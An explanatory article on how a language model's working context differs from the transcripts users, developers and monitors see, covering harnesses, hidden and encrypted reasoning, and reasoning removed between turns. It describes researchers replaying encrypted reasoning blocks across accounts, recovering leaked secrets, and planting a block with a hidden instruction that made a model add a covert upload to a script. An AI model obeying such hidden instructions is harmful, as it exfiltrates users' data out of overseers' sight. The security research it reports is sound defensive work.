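# When a language model's working context differs from the transcript people see

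## What the model reads and what a transcript records

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, adding one to the sequence and repeating. Chatbots work this way, and so do agents, which are models that software has connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The text that goes into the computation is the main part of the model's working context. Users, engineers and safety researchers later judge what the model did by reading a transcript, which is a record of the interaction. The transcript and the working context often contain different text. A transcript may lack an instruction that shaped an answer, or it may contain a document that never reached the model. Someone who assumes they are the same can misjudge why the model acted as it did and whether it would do so again.

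### One call to a model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, short pieces such as a word or part of a word, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The text becomes input tokens, the model produces output tokens one at a time, and the server turns these back into text, often while the model is still running. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one call can hold.

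People see a conversation as a series of messages, but the model gets a single sequence of tokens. A chat template, which comes with the model, does the conversion. It puts special marker tokens around each message to show where the message begins and whether it comes from the system (standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or a tool (the output of a command or a search). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, shows two chat models built on the same base model that need quite different markers, and warns that the wrong ones make such models perform drastically worse. For many models, the template also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Some models have a separate field for raw reasoning (or chain of thought), the text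 a model generates while working towards an answer.

These labels record where software placed a message, not necessarily who wrote it. For example, before the user's first request, Codex writes a message giving the current folder and the type of command line, and inserts it under the user's label.

The model normally keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's programming interface as stateless, so the application sends the full conversation every time, and the assistant messages in it need not come from the model. In a beta exception, the server holds the conversation and the application sends only what is new, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request. Codex also resends the conversation. When the model outputs a request to run a command, Codex runs it, appends the result to the earlier input and calls the model again. One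 message from the user can set off hundreds of these rounds. At each step, the model therefore has only what the application sent for that step. If the application left out an earlier exchange, the model cannot see it, even if it is still on the user's screen.

### The harness and the KV cache

The harness is the software around a model that assembles and sends its input, runs its tools, shortens its history and writes the logs. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, divides the harness into three procedures. One builds the context, one carries out the model's actions and collects the results, and one decides when to stop. On this definition, an agent is a model paired with a harness, so the same model in a different harness is a different agent.

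When a long history is resent, the server can usually avoid the delay of processing all of it again. For each token, a model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses in the computation for every later token. The KV cache stores these numbers so that the server can continue without processing the earlier tokens again. Providers reuse the stored numbers across calls when the new input begins with exactly the same tokens as an old one. This is why, as Bolin explains, Codex prefers to append a change to the end of the history rather than edit the middle. When the match is exact, the cache saves money and time and should not change the output. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, still rightly count it as part of the working context, since on some servers the stored state can survive a rollback that removed the text it came from.

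### When a transcript is enough

Let *c* be the working context of one call, meaning everything the server uses to compute the model's next token. It consists of the token sequence and any stored state carried over from earlier tokens. Let *y* be the next output, such as a sentence or a tool call. The model assigns each possible *y* a probability *p*(*y* | *c*). *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly describes a model as a learned function from context to output.

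Establishing what *c* was takes care. *EnactOpt* (2026), which deals with agents that act in a physical or simulated space, distinguishes the text that the harness's context-building code produces from the complete input, because the system that runs the model may add its own messages. Text missing from the first may still be in the second, so only the complete input settles whether the model received something. In tests of agents, the benchmark, the harness and the model provider each supply part of the input. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent received.

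A transcript is then *T* = *V*(*c*), where *V* selects what the display, log, grader or monitor keeps. A grader scores a run, and a monitor is a person or a model that reads transcripts to find misbehaviour. A single interaction can have several transcripts with different contents, because one *V* removes the system's instructions and another keeps only the final answer.

Call *T* sufficient for predicting the next output when

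*p*(*y* | *T*) = *p*(*y* | *c*).

The left side is the best forecast open to a reader who knows exactly how the model responds to any context, but has only *T* to go on. That reader must average over all the contexts *c′* that could lie behind the transcript:

*p*(*y* | *T*) = Σ *p*(*c′* | *T*) · *p*(*y* | *c′*), summed over *c′*.

These contexts must all give *y* the same probability for the equality to hold whichever one was real. A transcript can be sufficient but far from complete. For example, it can leave out a greeting that makes no difference to what comes next.

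The equality fails in the following invented case. A transcript shows a user asking an agent to tidy a folder, and two contexts fit it equally well. In one, the harness had added an instruction to ask before deleting anything, and the model deletes a file straight away with probability 0.02. In the other, the instruction is absent and the probability is 0.90. The best forecast from the transcript is 0.46, which is far from the correct probability in both cases. When the equality fails, the output depends on something the transcript doesn't determine, so a reader who explains the output from the transcript alone may name the wrong cause.

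The definition applies to one output at a time. A run of fifty calls has fifty working contexts, and a transcript can be sufficient at the third call and useless at the thirtieth. The definition also concerns a reader's forecast of the output, rather than the result of running the model on *T* instead of *c*. It covers only the model's input. The computation inside the network is never fully written out as text, and how much of it people can read from the network itself is a separate question.

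### Two directions of difference

The more familiar difference is that the model has text the reader lacks. In Codex, the provider's server, not the developer's software, supplies the content of the system message. Raw reasoning may come back to the application only as an encrypted block, which the application can return with its next request but cannot read. The developer's own logs can contain even less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a logging standard still in development, recommends recording details such as the model's name and the number of input and output tokens, but by default it leaves out the instructions, inputs and outputs.

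A transcript can also contain text that is missing from the model's context. This is easier to overlook, because nothing in the transcript looks absent. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder once a conversation passes a set length. The server makes this change before the prompt reaches the model, while the application keeps the full, unmodified history. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of a trial, which for the company's own interface is the full list of messages at the end of the run. With context editing switched on, that list can include tool results that were not in the model's last call. Compaction has the same effect on whole stretches of a session, because it replaces the older part of a long history with a summary.

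Strictly speaking, *V* then draws on the harness's saved history as well as on *c*. The test for sufficiency doesn't change. Extra text can make a forecast wrong, just as missing text can, if the reader can't tell that the model didn't have the extra text.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this kind of loss in an agent that uses Linux kernel traces (detailed recordings of system activity) to look for the causes of computer faults. The agent's harness cut every long tool result after a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window. The results always listed their fields in the same order, so the harness kept removing the same ones. Across 742 calls whose results were cut, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while another list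 from the same results reached it in 99.3%.

In a controlled experiment, the agent named the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and in 14 of 15 without it, but the median number of tool calls was 68 with the cut, up from 53. A developer looking at the full results would see an agent repeatedly querying for data it had apparently just received, and could easily blame a weak model. It is less certain whether the cut also causes wrong answers. On one recording from a real deployment, the agent named the right service in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the cut, but Sehgal and colleagues leave the question open.

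They could count the losses only because they had stored both the full version of each tool result and the version the model received. If they had logged only the delivered text, the log would have matched the model's input exactly, but neither would have contained the missing rows.

### One session, four readers

An agent session can have four kinds of reader. The user sees what appears on the screen. The developer who built the application on the model sees a log. A monitor receives whatever its designers pass to it. For example, one classifier that Anthropic built to approve or block an agent's actions receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The model provider runs the server that holds the working context.

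In the invented session below, a user wants an agent to clear out old test data. The harness cuts the end off a long folder listing before passing it to the model, but saves the whole listing in the developer's log. The user's screen shows the agent's actions without their results. The monitor works like Anthropic's classifier.

| Line of the session | User's screen | Developer's log | Monitor's input | Provider's server |
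|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request: delete old test data, keep customer uploads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Tool call: list the data folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. End of the listing: a note that folder 7 holds customer uploads | No | Yes | No | **No (dropped)** |
| 4. Raw reasoning: no sign of uploads, so folder 7 is test data | **No (hidden)** | Encrypted | No | Yes |
| 5. Tool call: delete folder 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
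| 6. Closing message: the old test data is gone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The developer's log makes the agent look at fault, because it shows a note that folder 7 belongs to customers and, two lines later, the agent deleting that folder. Anyone predicting line 5 from that log would have thought the deletion unlikely, but it was the likely next step given the actual working context. The monitor's record shows a request to delete data followed by a deletion, so nothing in it looks wrong. An engineer at the provider who could read line 4 would understand that the model took the folder for test data, but could not tell that the listing had originally continued and identified it as customer data. Finding the real cause requires comparing the developer's log with the provider's copy. If the developer had kept OpenTelemetry's default, the log would not have contained the listing needed for that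 comparison.

A difference between the transcript and the working context is not in itself evidence of deception, and nobody in this session set out to mislead anyone. People hide text on purpose, often for good reasons. OpenTelemetry omits prompts and outputs by default because they are often large and likely to contain personal data, so they can be expensive to store and are sometimes subject to regulation.

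Dropping text can also help the model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model on 169 programming tasks with a small context window of 20,480 tokens. With the full history in view, the model solved 43 tasks. With a harness that shortened older tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled, the model solved 72. The comparison cannot separate the effects of shortening and intervention, but space was clearly scarce in the full-history runs, which ended as soon as the history filled the window. In one run with shortening, the harness cut a tool result from 26,684 characters to 512 in the model's view and kept the full text on file.

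## Reasoning that providers hide from users

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer it. One request can produce three texts: the raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, and the answer. The raw reasoning includes false starts and abandoned plans. Providers offer the summary to people who want to follow the model's work.

The model computes its answer from the raw reasoning, so that reasoning is part of the working context. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that a separate model writes the summary and that the reasoning model never receives it, so the summary is not part of that context. A transcript that shows the summary in place of the raw reasoning therefore omits text that shaped the answer and includes text that had no effect on it.

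### What each provider returns

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold raw reasoning from users and from developers who build on their programming interfaces (APIs).

| Provider | Raw reasoning | Summary | What the application carries into the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not returned | On request | An encrypted block, or a reference to a response that OpenAI stores |
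| Anthropic | Not returned | On request for newer models, by default for older ones | An encrypted block |
| Google | Not returned | On request | An encrypted block, or a reference to a conversation that Google stores |
| Open-weight models | Readable by whoever runs the model | Not needed | Plain text |

OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a model used and bills for them, so customers pay for text they cannot read or count themselves. Some customers must verify their organisation before they can get reasoning summaries from the latest models.

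Developers who build on Anthropic's models can choose between display settings, but none returns the raw reasoning. On Claude Opus 4.7 and most later models, the default setting leaves the reasoning summary empty. A newer setting, still in beta, shows only summaries of the short progress notes that some models write for the user between tool calls. When the application sends a note back with the next request, the model receives the full version, which the user never saw. On several recent models, Anthropic may also refuse requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer.

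By default, Google returns only the final output. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an optional summary of the reasoning, which can be empty if the model reasoned very little or reasoned in images.

The developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and read every token. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, observes that the reasoning of these models can be long and confusing, and considers this a good reason to keep it apart from what users normally see. OpenAI's API specification, quoted in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, includes a field for the clear-text reasoning of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still withhold the reasoning from users.

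With closed models, users see the answer and sometimes a summary of the reasoning. Developers get the same text plus an encrypted block. A developer's monitor can read only what the developer can, but the provider's monitors can read everything. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI lists monitoring agents' reasoning as one of its layers of defence.

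### From o1 to hidden by default

Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved a model's results, and the model wrote the steps in its reply. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and said it would not show users the raw reasoning.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why the company hid its model's reasoning from users. OpenAI hoped to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating the user. To do this, it had to give the model "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so it could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or to please users. Without such training, the reasoning might contain things the company did not want to show the public. OpenAI also cited user experience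 and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answer.

Users of o1 got a summary of the model's reasoning. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a post on the blog Asimov's Addendum, developers at first didn't get a summary, although they paid for every reasoning token. The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed all users the full reasoning of its R1 model. The feature was popular and pressured Western companies to do the same.

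According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic also turned off the summary by default, though developers can request it. Closed providers have thus become less open about their models' reasoning since DeepSeek's release.

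### The arguments for hiding and for disclosure

The commercial reason for hiding reasoning is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Raw reasoning is more useful for this than answers alone because it contains the steps, which the new model can learn to imitate directly. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who used only the visible answers and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on 10,000 prompts. They trained one model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from these texts, then trained a small open model on the reconstructions. This model scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% when trained on answers alone. Training on the real reasoning would presumably work better still. The experiment also suggests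 that showing summaries instead of raw reasoning only partly protects against distillation, since the reconstructions drew on the summaries.

Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs that distillation had already happened. They gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on each of 30 hard questions and let it continue freely. With that opening, Kimi's best-matching answers shared more words and phrases with Claude's answer on 29 of the questions than they did without it. Another open model, Inkling, showed no comparable change. The researchers call the evidence suggestive but inconclusive, because it cannot establish that Kimi's developers trained the model on Claude's reasoning.

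Distillation is also a safety concern, according to *Preserved thinking*, a notice from Anthropic to developers. A copied model can gain capabilities without the original developer's safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

Raw reasoning can also contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. Providers train models to withhold dangerous information from users, but not necessarily to avoid it while reasoning. In one test, Panfilov and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 about cars that are easy to steal and told it to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the reasoning discussed the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

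OpenAI's argument about monitoring is different because it presents secrecy as a way to keep the reasoning honest. Asimov's Addendum describes the worry that if the public could read the reasoning, the company would have an incentive to clean it up in training, and the model might learn not to write down bad thoughts. This is a prediction about how a company would behave under pressure. A provider could publish raw reasoning without cleaning it up in training, but one embarrassing screenshot could make that policy hard to keep.

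Asimov's Addendum argues that because people already use these models to assist lawyers, advise doctors and write software, they need to be able to examine how a model reached its conclusion. It proposes different levels of access: full reasoning for businesses with critical applications, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and auditable decision processes for regulators of high-risk systems. Panfilov and colleagues argue that many outside readers could oversee models in a way that a small group of safety researchers cannot. They suggest that providers consider ending encryption of older models' reasoning, which is less valuable to competitors.

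Providers' reasons for hiding a model's reasoning are mostly reasons not to show it to everyone. An auditor who reads a few hundred sessions under contract poses no distillation threat and puts little pressure on the provider to make the reasoning presentable. Giving business customers full access is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because distillers are also customers. Anthropic says they often use thousands of fake accounts.

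### How far to trust a summary

Most people outside the provider can see only the summary of the reasoning, and its accuracy is hard to check. Panfilov and colleagues could compare the summary with the reasoning because they had found a way to recover the reasoning from encrypted blocks. The recovered text was roughly five times as long as the summary.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 had to find the smallest possible sum of distances from a point to the five corners of a pentagon. In the summary of its reasoning, the model applies the law of cosines, notices right-angled triangles and sets up coordinates. The recovered reasoning identifies the question as a known competition problem and gives the correct answer, 60, before starting on the geometry. Someone using the problem to test mathematical ability would conclude from the summary that the model had worked out the answer, when it had probably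 remembered it.

Panfilov and colleagues report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but don't say how common they are. They also found reasoning by GPT-5 in a clipped, half-grammatical style that was very hard to follow. Readers who see only a fluent summary of such text can't tell how hard the original was to read.

### The encrypted block

The model often needs its earlier reasoning, for instance to continue after a tool result arrives. The provider could keep that reasoning on its own servers, but in many cases it sends the application an encrypted block instead.

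Let *x*₁ be the user's request, *r*₁ the raw reasoning, *y*₁ the answer or tool call, and *x*₂ the next message or tool result. The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The server gives the model *x*₁, and the model writes *r*₁ and *y*₁.
2. The server encrypts *r*₁ with a key that only the provider holds. It also adds an authentication tag, a short code computed from the encrypted text and the key. If anyone changes a single character of the block, the tag no longer fits.
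3. The server sends the application the block *b*₁, the output *y*₁ and, if the developer asked for it, a summary *s*₁. The application stores them.
4. With the next request, the application returns *b*₁ unchanged, along with *x*₁, *y*₁ and *x*₂.
5. The server checks the tag, decrypts *b*₁ and puts *r*₁ back in its original place. The model continues from there.

The developer's log of this exchange contains *x*₁, *b*₁, *s*₁, *y*₁ and *x*₂, while the working context for the second call contains *x*₁, *r*₁, *y*₁ and *x*₂. Some services refuse to continue if the developer leaves out the block *b*₁. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* requires developers to return the blocks even at the lowest reasoning setting, and Anthropic requires developers to return them within a chain of tool calls.

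This arrangement suits a stateless service, because any free server can handle the next request and the provider avoids storing reasoning for every open conversation. Developers control the history and can branch it or return to an earlier point. The provider can also serve customers with a zero-retention agreement, which bars it from keeping their data after a request. OpenAI returns encrypted blocks by default to those customers and to any developer who switches storage off.

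Alternatively, the server can keep the reasoning and give the application only a reference to it, so the application has no encrypted block to leak. OpenAI and Google both offer this option. Panfilov and colleagues recommend it as a robust defence, though it requires more storage and makes the service more complicated. The developer still cannot read the reasoning and no longer has an encrypted copy of it.

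### Blocks that worked in other people's sessions

The tag shows that a block is genuine and unaltered, but by itself it doesn't show that the block belongs to the conversation in which it arrives. The cryptographer Matthew Green tested this in May 2026 and published the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering. OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers returned an error when he changed a block, but they accepted unchanged old blocks from earlier in the session, another session or a different account. OpenAI's blocks also worked across models.

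A server might accept a block without the model using it, so Green looked for effects on the output. In one test, the model reasoned about a social security number in a session on one account. Green sent the block from that session to a new session on another account, where the model produced the same number without any prompting. Most of his replays had no visible effect, but this one showed that text in a block from another session could reach the model and influence its output.

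Green inferred that each provider probably protected all customers' reasoning with a single key. That key would also cover customers with zero-retention agreements, who might assume that no one could use their data after the request ended.

In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues extended the tests to Google and many more models. Blocks again worked across users, and mostly across models. Every Gemini model they tested accepted blocks from every other, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from earlier generations. Claude models accepted one another's blocks, except those from Claude Fable 5, which worked only with Fable 5.

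The team then recovered the text of 315,320 reasoning blocks from 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models. It had no original text for comparison, but it checked the method on 120 programming problems per model. The median recovered text was exactly as long as the reasoning the provider had billed for, and between 82% and 89% of the texts were within 5% of that length. The similar lengths are good evidence that little was missing, but they can't confirm that every word is correct.

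The blocks contained 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys (secret keys that give programs access to online services). A language model labelled the items, so the counts are approximate. Much of the personal information belonged to invented people in benchmark tasks, but the sessions of real users alone contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but a session has many blocks, so 4.9% of the sessions leaked at least one item.

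In a broader count of private items in real users' sessions, 64 of 704 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Panfilov and colleagues offer two explanations. The application may have silently supplied the information from a stored memory, without the user ever typing it. Or the user may have deleted it from the visible text before publishing but could not delete it from the block.

Attempts to remove sensitive data often caused the leak. When a user asked an agent to do this, the model went through the history and listed in its reasoning the values it had to remove. In one published session, OpenAI's Codex listed a set of API keys this way while preparing a code repository for release. The encrypted blocks could then still hold the keys after they were gone from the visible files.

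Foreign blocks could also carry instructions. In a demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues placed a block with a hidden instruction in a session about an unrelated task. The user asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, and the model wrote one that also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. Nothing in the readable conversation mentioned an upload. A developer who checked the log for the cause would have seen the block only as random-looking characters.

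### The providers' responses

Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications in replayed blocks but said it might add a warning to its documentation. The later report by Panfilov and colleagues had more effect. They write that every provider acknowledged it, and by August 2026 their attacks no longer worked.

When an application returns a reasoning block, Anthropic's server now returns an error if the system instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed since the block was produced. This conversation check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. A second check restricts blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to the account that made them or a linked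 one. Anthropic introduced the conversation check to guard against distillation, but says the account check also protects people whose transcripts are shared or leaked.

OpenAI removes a reasoning block if it comes from another organisation, another model family, or a more capable model than the one in use. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes a block if the developer has edited earlier content or if the request names a different end user.

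These checks interfere with some ordinary work, because developers edit histories for good reasons, such as shortening a long session or correcting an instruction. The checks also create another difference between the log and the model's context. When OpenAI removes a block, or when Anthropic receives one from an unlinked account, the request still goes through. The developer's saved history contains the block, but the model answers without the reasoning inside it. OpenAI lists the reason for each removal in a field of its response, but the log includes this only if the developer records that field.

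### A log its owner cannot read

The fixes make it harder for strangers to use a block but don't help the developer read it. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna looked for the reasoning in the logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer. He found a 600-character string but no readable text. He understood from the documentation that the full reasoning was available only under an enterprise agreement, and he advises developers to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

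A provider could decrypt the reasoning blocks in an unedited log and rebuild the model's working context almost exactly. A developer with the same log cannot tell what reasoning the blocks contain, so the log may be far from sufficient for them to reconstruct that context.

Before publishing a log, a developer can search the readable text for names and passwords but cannot search the encrypted reasoning blocks. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise removing the blocks and treating as compromised any secret that an agent handled in a session that has already been published. They also warn against relying on encryption to keep the reasoning confidential, because the model must still receive it unencrypted. Removing the blocks protects the people whose information is in the log, but if anyone later resumes the session, the model will not have its earlier reasoning.

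For blocks that are already public, they propose that providers retire the old keys and refuse everything encrypted with them. Customers could then continue old sessions with the reasoning intact only if the provider first re-encrypted it for them. The same would apply to anyone who reran an old incident to find out why an agent acted as it did.

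## Reasoning removed from the context between turns

Many systems delete the reasoning behind earlier answers as soon as the user sends a new message, but keep the earlier questions and answers. The model may therefore not receive every reasoning block, even if the application sends them all back unchanged.

A turn begins with a user's message and ends when the model completes its answer, often after many tool calls. In a system that removes reasoning between turns, the model keeps its reasoning until the turn ends. When the user writes again, the system removes that reasoning, and the server processes the history, in Anthropic's words, "as if the thinking blocks were never there".

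The rule dates back to the first commercial reasoning models. OpenAI's original documentation for o1, quoted by a user in the forum thread *How does multi-turn conversation work in the o1-preview Chat Completion API?*, said that the model discards its reasoning tokens after answering. DeepSeek instructed developers in *Reasoning Model* to remove the reasoning themselves, and the server returned an error if they sent any back. The version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* that recommended GPT-5.5 still described the rule.

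### Why delete it

Old reasoning takes up space in the context and costs money. According to OpenAI, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response, and whatever stays in the history counts as input to every later request. If each turn takes one request and produces *r* tokens of reasoning, all of which are kept, the request for turn *n* includes (*n* − 1)*r* tokens of old reasoning, and the first *n* requests together include *r* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, the twentieth request includes 95,000 tokens of old reasoning, and the first twenty requests include a total of 950,000.

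Caching weakens the argument that removing reasoning lowers cost. When the server deletes reasoning from the middle of a history, it cannot reuse the KV cache beyond that point. Anthropic says that keeping reasoning makes better use of the cache and does not harm performance. Mistral AI warns developers that removing reasoning harms performance.

Whether to remove old reasoning also depends on how the model was trained. Fireworks AI, which trains and hosts models for other companies, offers one mode that removes reasoning whenever the user starts a new turn and another that keeps it throughout. It advises developers to handle reasoning the same way when serving a model as they did when training it. Otherwise, a model trained without old reasoning would get an unfamiliar kind of history, while one trained with it would lose information it had learned to use.

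### Which models keep it now

Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly keep earlier reasoning.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns, by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept |
| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | Removed |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family | Kept |
| OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 | Removed |
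| DeepSeek's models | Depends on tools |

DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* requires developers to return the reasoning if the model made a tool call, and otherwise leaves it out of later turns. A Chinese version of the guide instead bases this on whether the request offers the model any tools. The two rules give different results when tools were available but the model never used one.

Developers can override some of these defaults. OpenAI's `reasoning.context` setting lets them keep reasoning from all turns or only from the current one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends keeping everything while a task's goals and assumptions stay the same, and dropping earlier reasoning once it is no longer relevant. When the setting keeps only the current turn's reasoning, the application can still send old reasoning blocks, but the server leaves them out of the model's input.

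Anthropic's equivalent, `clear_thinking_20251015`, lets the developer choose how many recent turns keep their reasoning. If the developer switches it on without giving a number, the value defaults to 1, even on models that would otherwise keep all reasoning. The count includes the turn in progress, so when the user has just sent a new message, a value of 1 clears the reasoning from every earlier turn.

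Reasoning can also disappear when a conversation moves to another model. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so the server drops those blocks when Opus takes over. If the conversation returns to Fable, the reasoning comes back, because the server never changed the saved messages. The developer may not have chosen the switch. Anthropic notes that a router can make it, as can a fallback system after one model refuses a request.

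### Asking a model why it chose something

In this invented example, a user needs a meeting room for three days and has €1,300 to spend. Room A costs €400 a day. Room B costs €1,250 for the week and is nearer the station. In its reasoning, the model assumes the user will need a fourth day to set up. That would bring room A to €1,600, so the model rejects it as too expensive. It answers only "Book room B", and the user asks, "Why B?"

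| Text | User's screen | Model's context, reasoning kept | Model's context, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, with prices and locations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning: with a set-up day, A is over budget | No | Yes | **No** |
| Answer: book room B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question: why B? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the reasoning is still in the context, the model can mention the set-up day, and the user can reply that three days are enough. If it is gone, the model has only the request, its recommendation and the question. Both rooms fit the budget for three days, and A is €50 cheaper, so the model has to find another reason for choosing B. It will probably mention the station, which is a true and sensible reason to book B but isn't why the model chose it, so the user never learns about the mistaken assumption.

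Call the request *x*₁, the reasoning *r*₁, the first answer *y*₁, the question *x*₂ and the explanation *y*₂. After the removal, the model draws its explanation from

*p*(*y*₂ | *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂),

and *r*₁ does not appear in this expression. Suppose that in another run the model really had chosen B for the station. The visible text would be the same, so every possible explanation would have the same probability as before. The explanation therefore cannot help anyone tell the two runs apart. It is a reconstruction from the visible text, even if the model words it as a memory ("I chose B because...").

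If there are no hidden instructions, the visible conversation is now sufficient, in the sense defined earlier, for predicting the model's explanation, but still not for explaining the original choice.

A model's reconstruction of its removed reasoning can be right. If the facts in the request strongly favor one option, they probably also decided the model's original choice. But the user can't tell whether a reconstruction is correct by reading it. If the reasoning stays in the context, the model can refer to it when explaining the choice, though it may still misdescribe it.

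On models that strip old reasoning, a new user message such as "Why B?" ends the turn, and the server removes the reasoning before the model reads the question. A user who wants the reason for a recommendation does better to ask for both at once, while the reasoning is still in context. A reason written in the visible answer stays in the history.

### The Claude Code bug of March 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes what happened when the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lost its earlier reasoning by accident. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning so that the model still has its reasons for edits and tool calls from earlier in a session.

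On March 26, Anthropic released a change to make it faster and cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Such sessions would no longer be in the server's cache, so the server would have to process the whole history again, and a shorter history would reduce that work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user leaves a session of 900,000 tokens idle for an hour and then uses up a significant part of their allowance with the next message alone.

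Anthropic intended Claude Code to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. To do this, Anthropic used the clearing setting described above, with a value of 1. Because of a bug, once a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code sent that setting with every request for the rest of the session, so the model lost the previous turn's reasoning at each new turn. If the user sent a follow-up message while the model was using a tool, that message started a new turn, and the model lost its reasoning about the work it was still doing.

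The model kept working, but, in Anthropic's words, "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug also raised the costs that the change was supposed to reduce. Requests with missing reasoning no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

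The bug was hard to find. It occurred only in sessions that had sat idle, so a test that began with a fresh session would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it difficult to reproduce. One was an internal Anthropic experiment on how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by employees.

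Two other changes added to the confusion. Claude Code ran at a lower default level of reasoning effort from March 4 to April 7, which also prompted complaints, and an instruction to write less caused another drop in quality after April 16. Anthropic took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause of the reasoning bug, and fixed it on April 10, 15 days after releasing the faulty code. It later ran its automated reviewer on that code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

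Anthropic described the mechanism in detail but gave no figures for how many sessions the bug affected or how much it lowered the quality of the work. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and, according to InfoQ, found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. The lower effort setting could explain both findings, so they don't show how much the bug contributed.

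### A controlled comparison

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested removing reasoning on its own as a small part of a study of compaction. They used PaperBench, where an agent tries to reproduce a machine-learning paper by writing the code from scratch, and another model grades the code against a detailed list of requirements. Whenever a run reached 160,000 tokens, the harness had the agent summarise its work and continue from the summary. In one version, the harness first deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the agent had to write its summary from the remaining messages and tool calls.

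Deleting the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's average score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. On a second test, in which agents rebuilt existing programs, the compaction method made no significant difference for any of the models.

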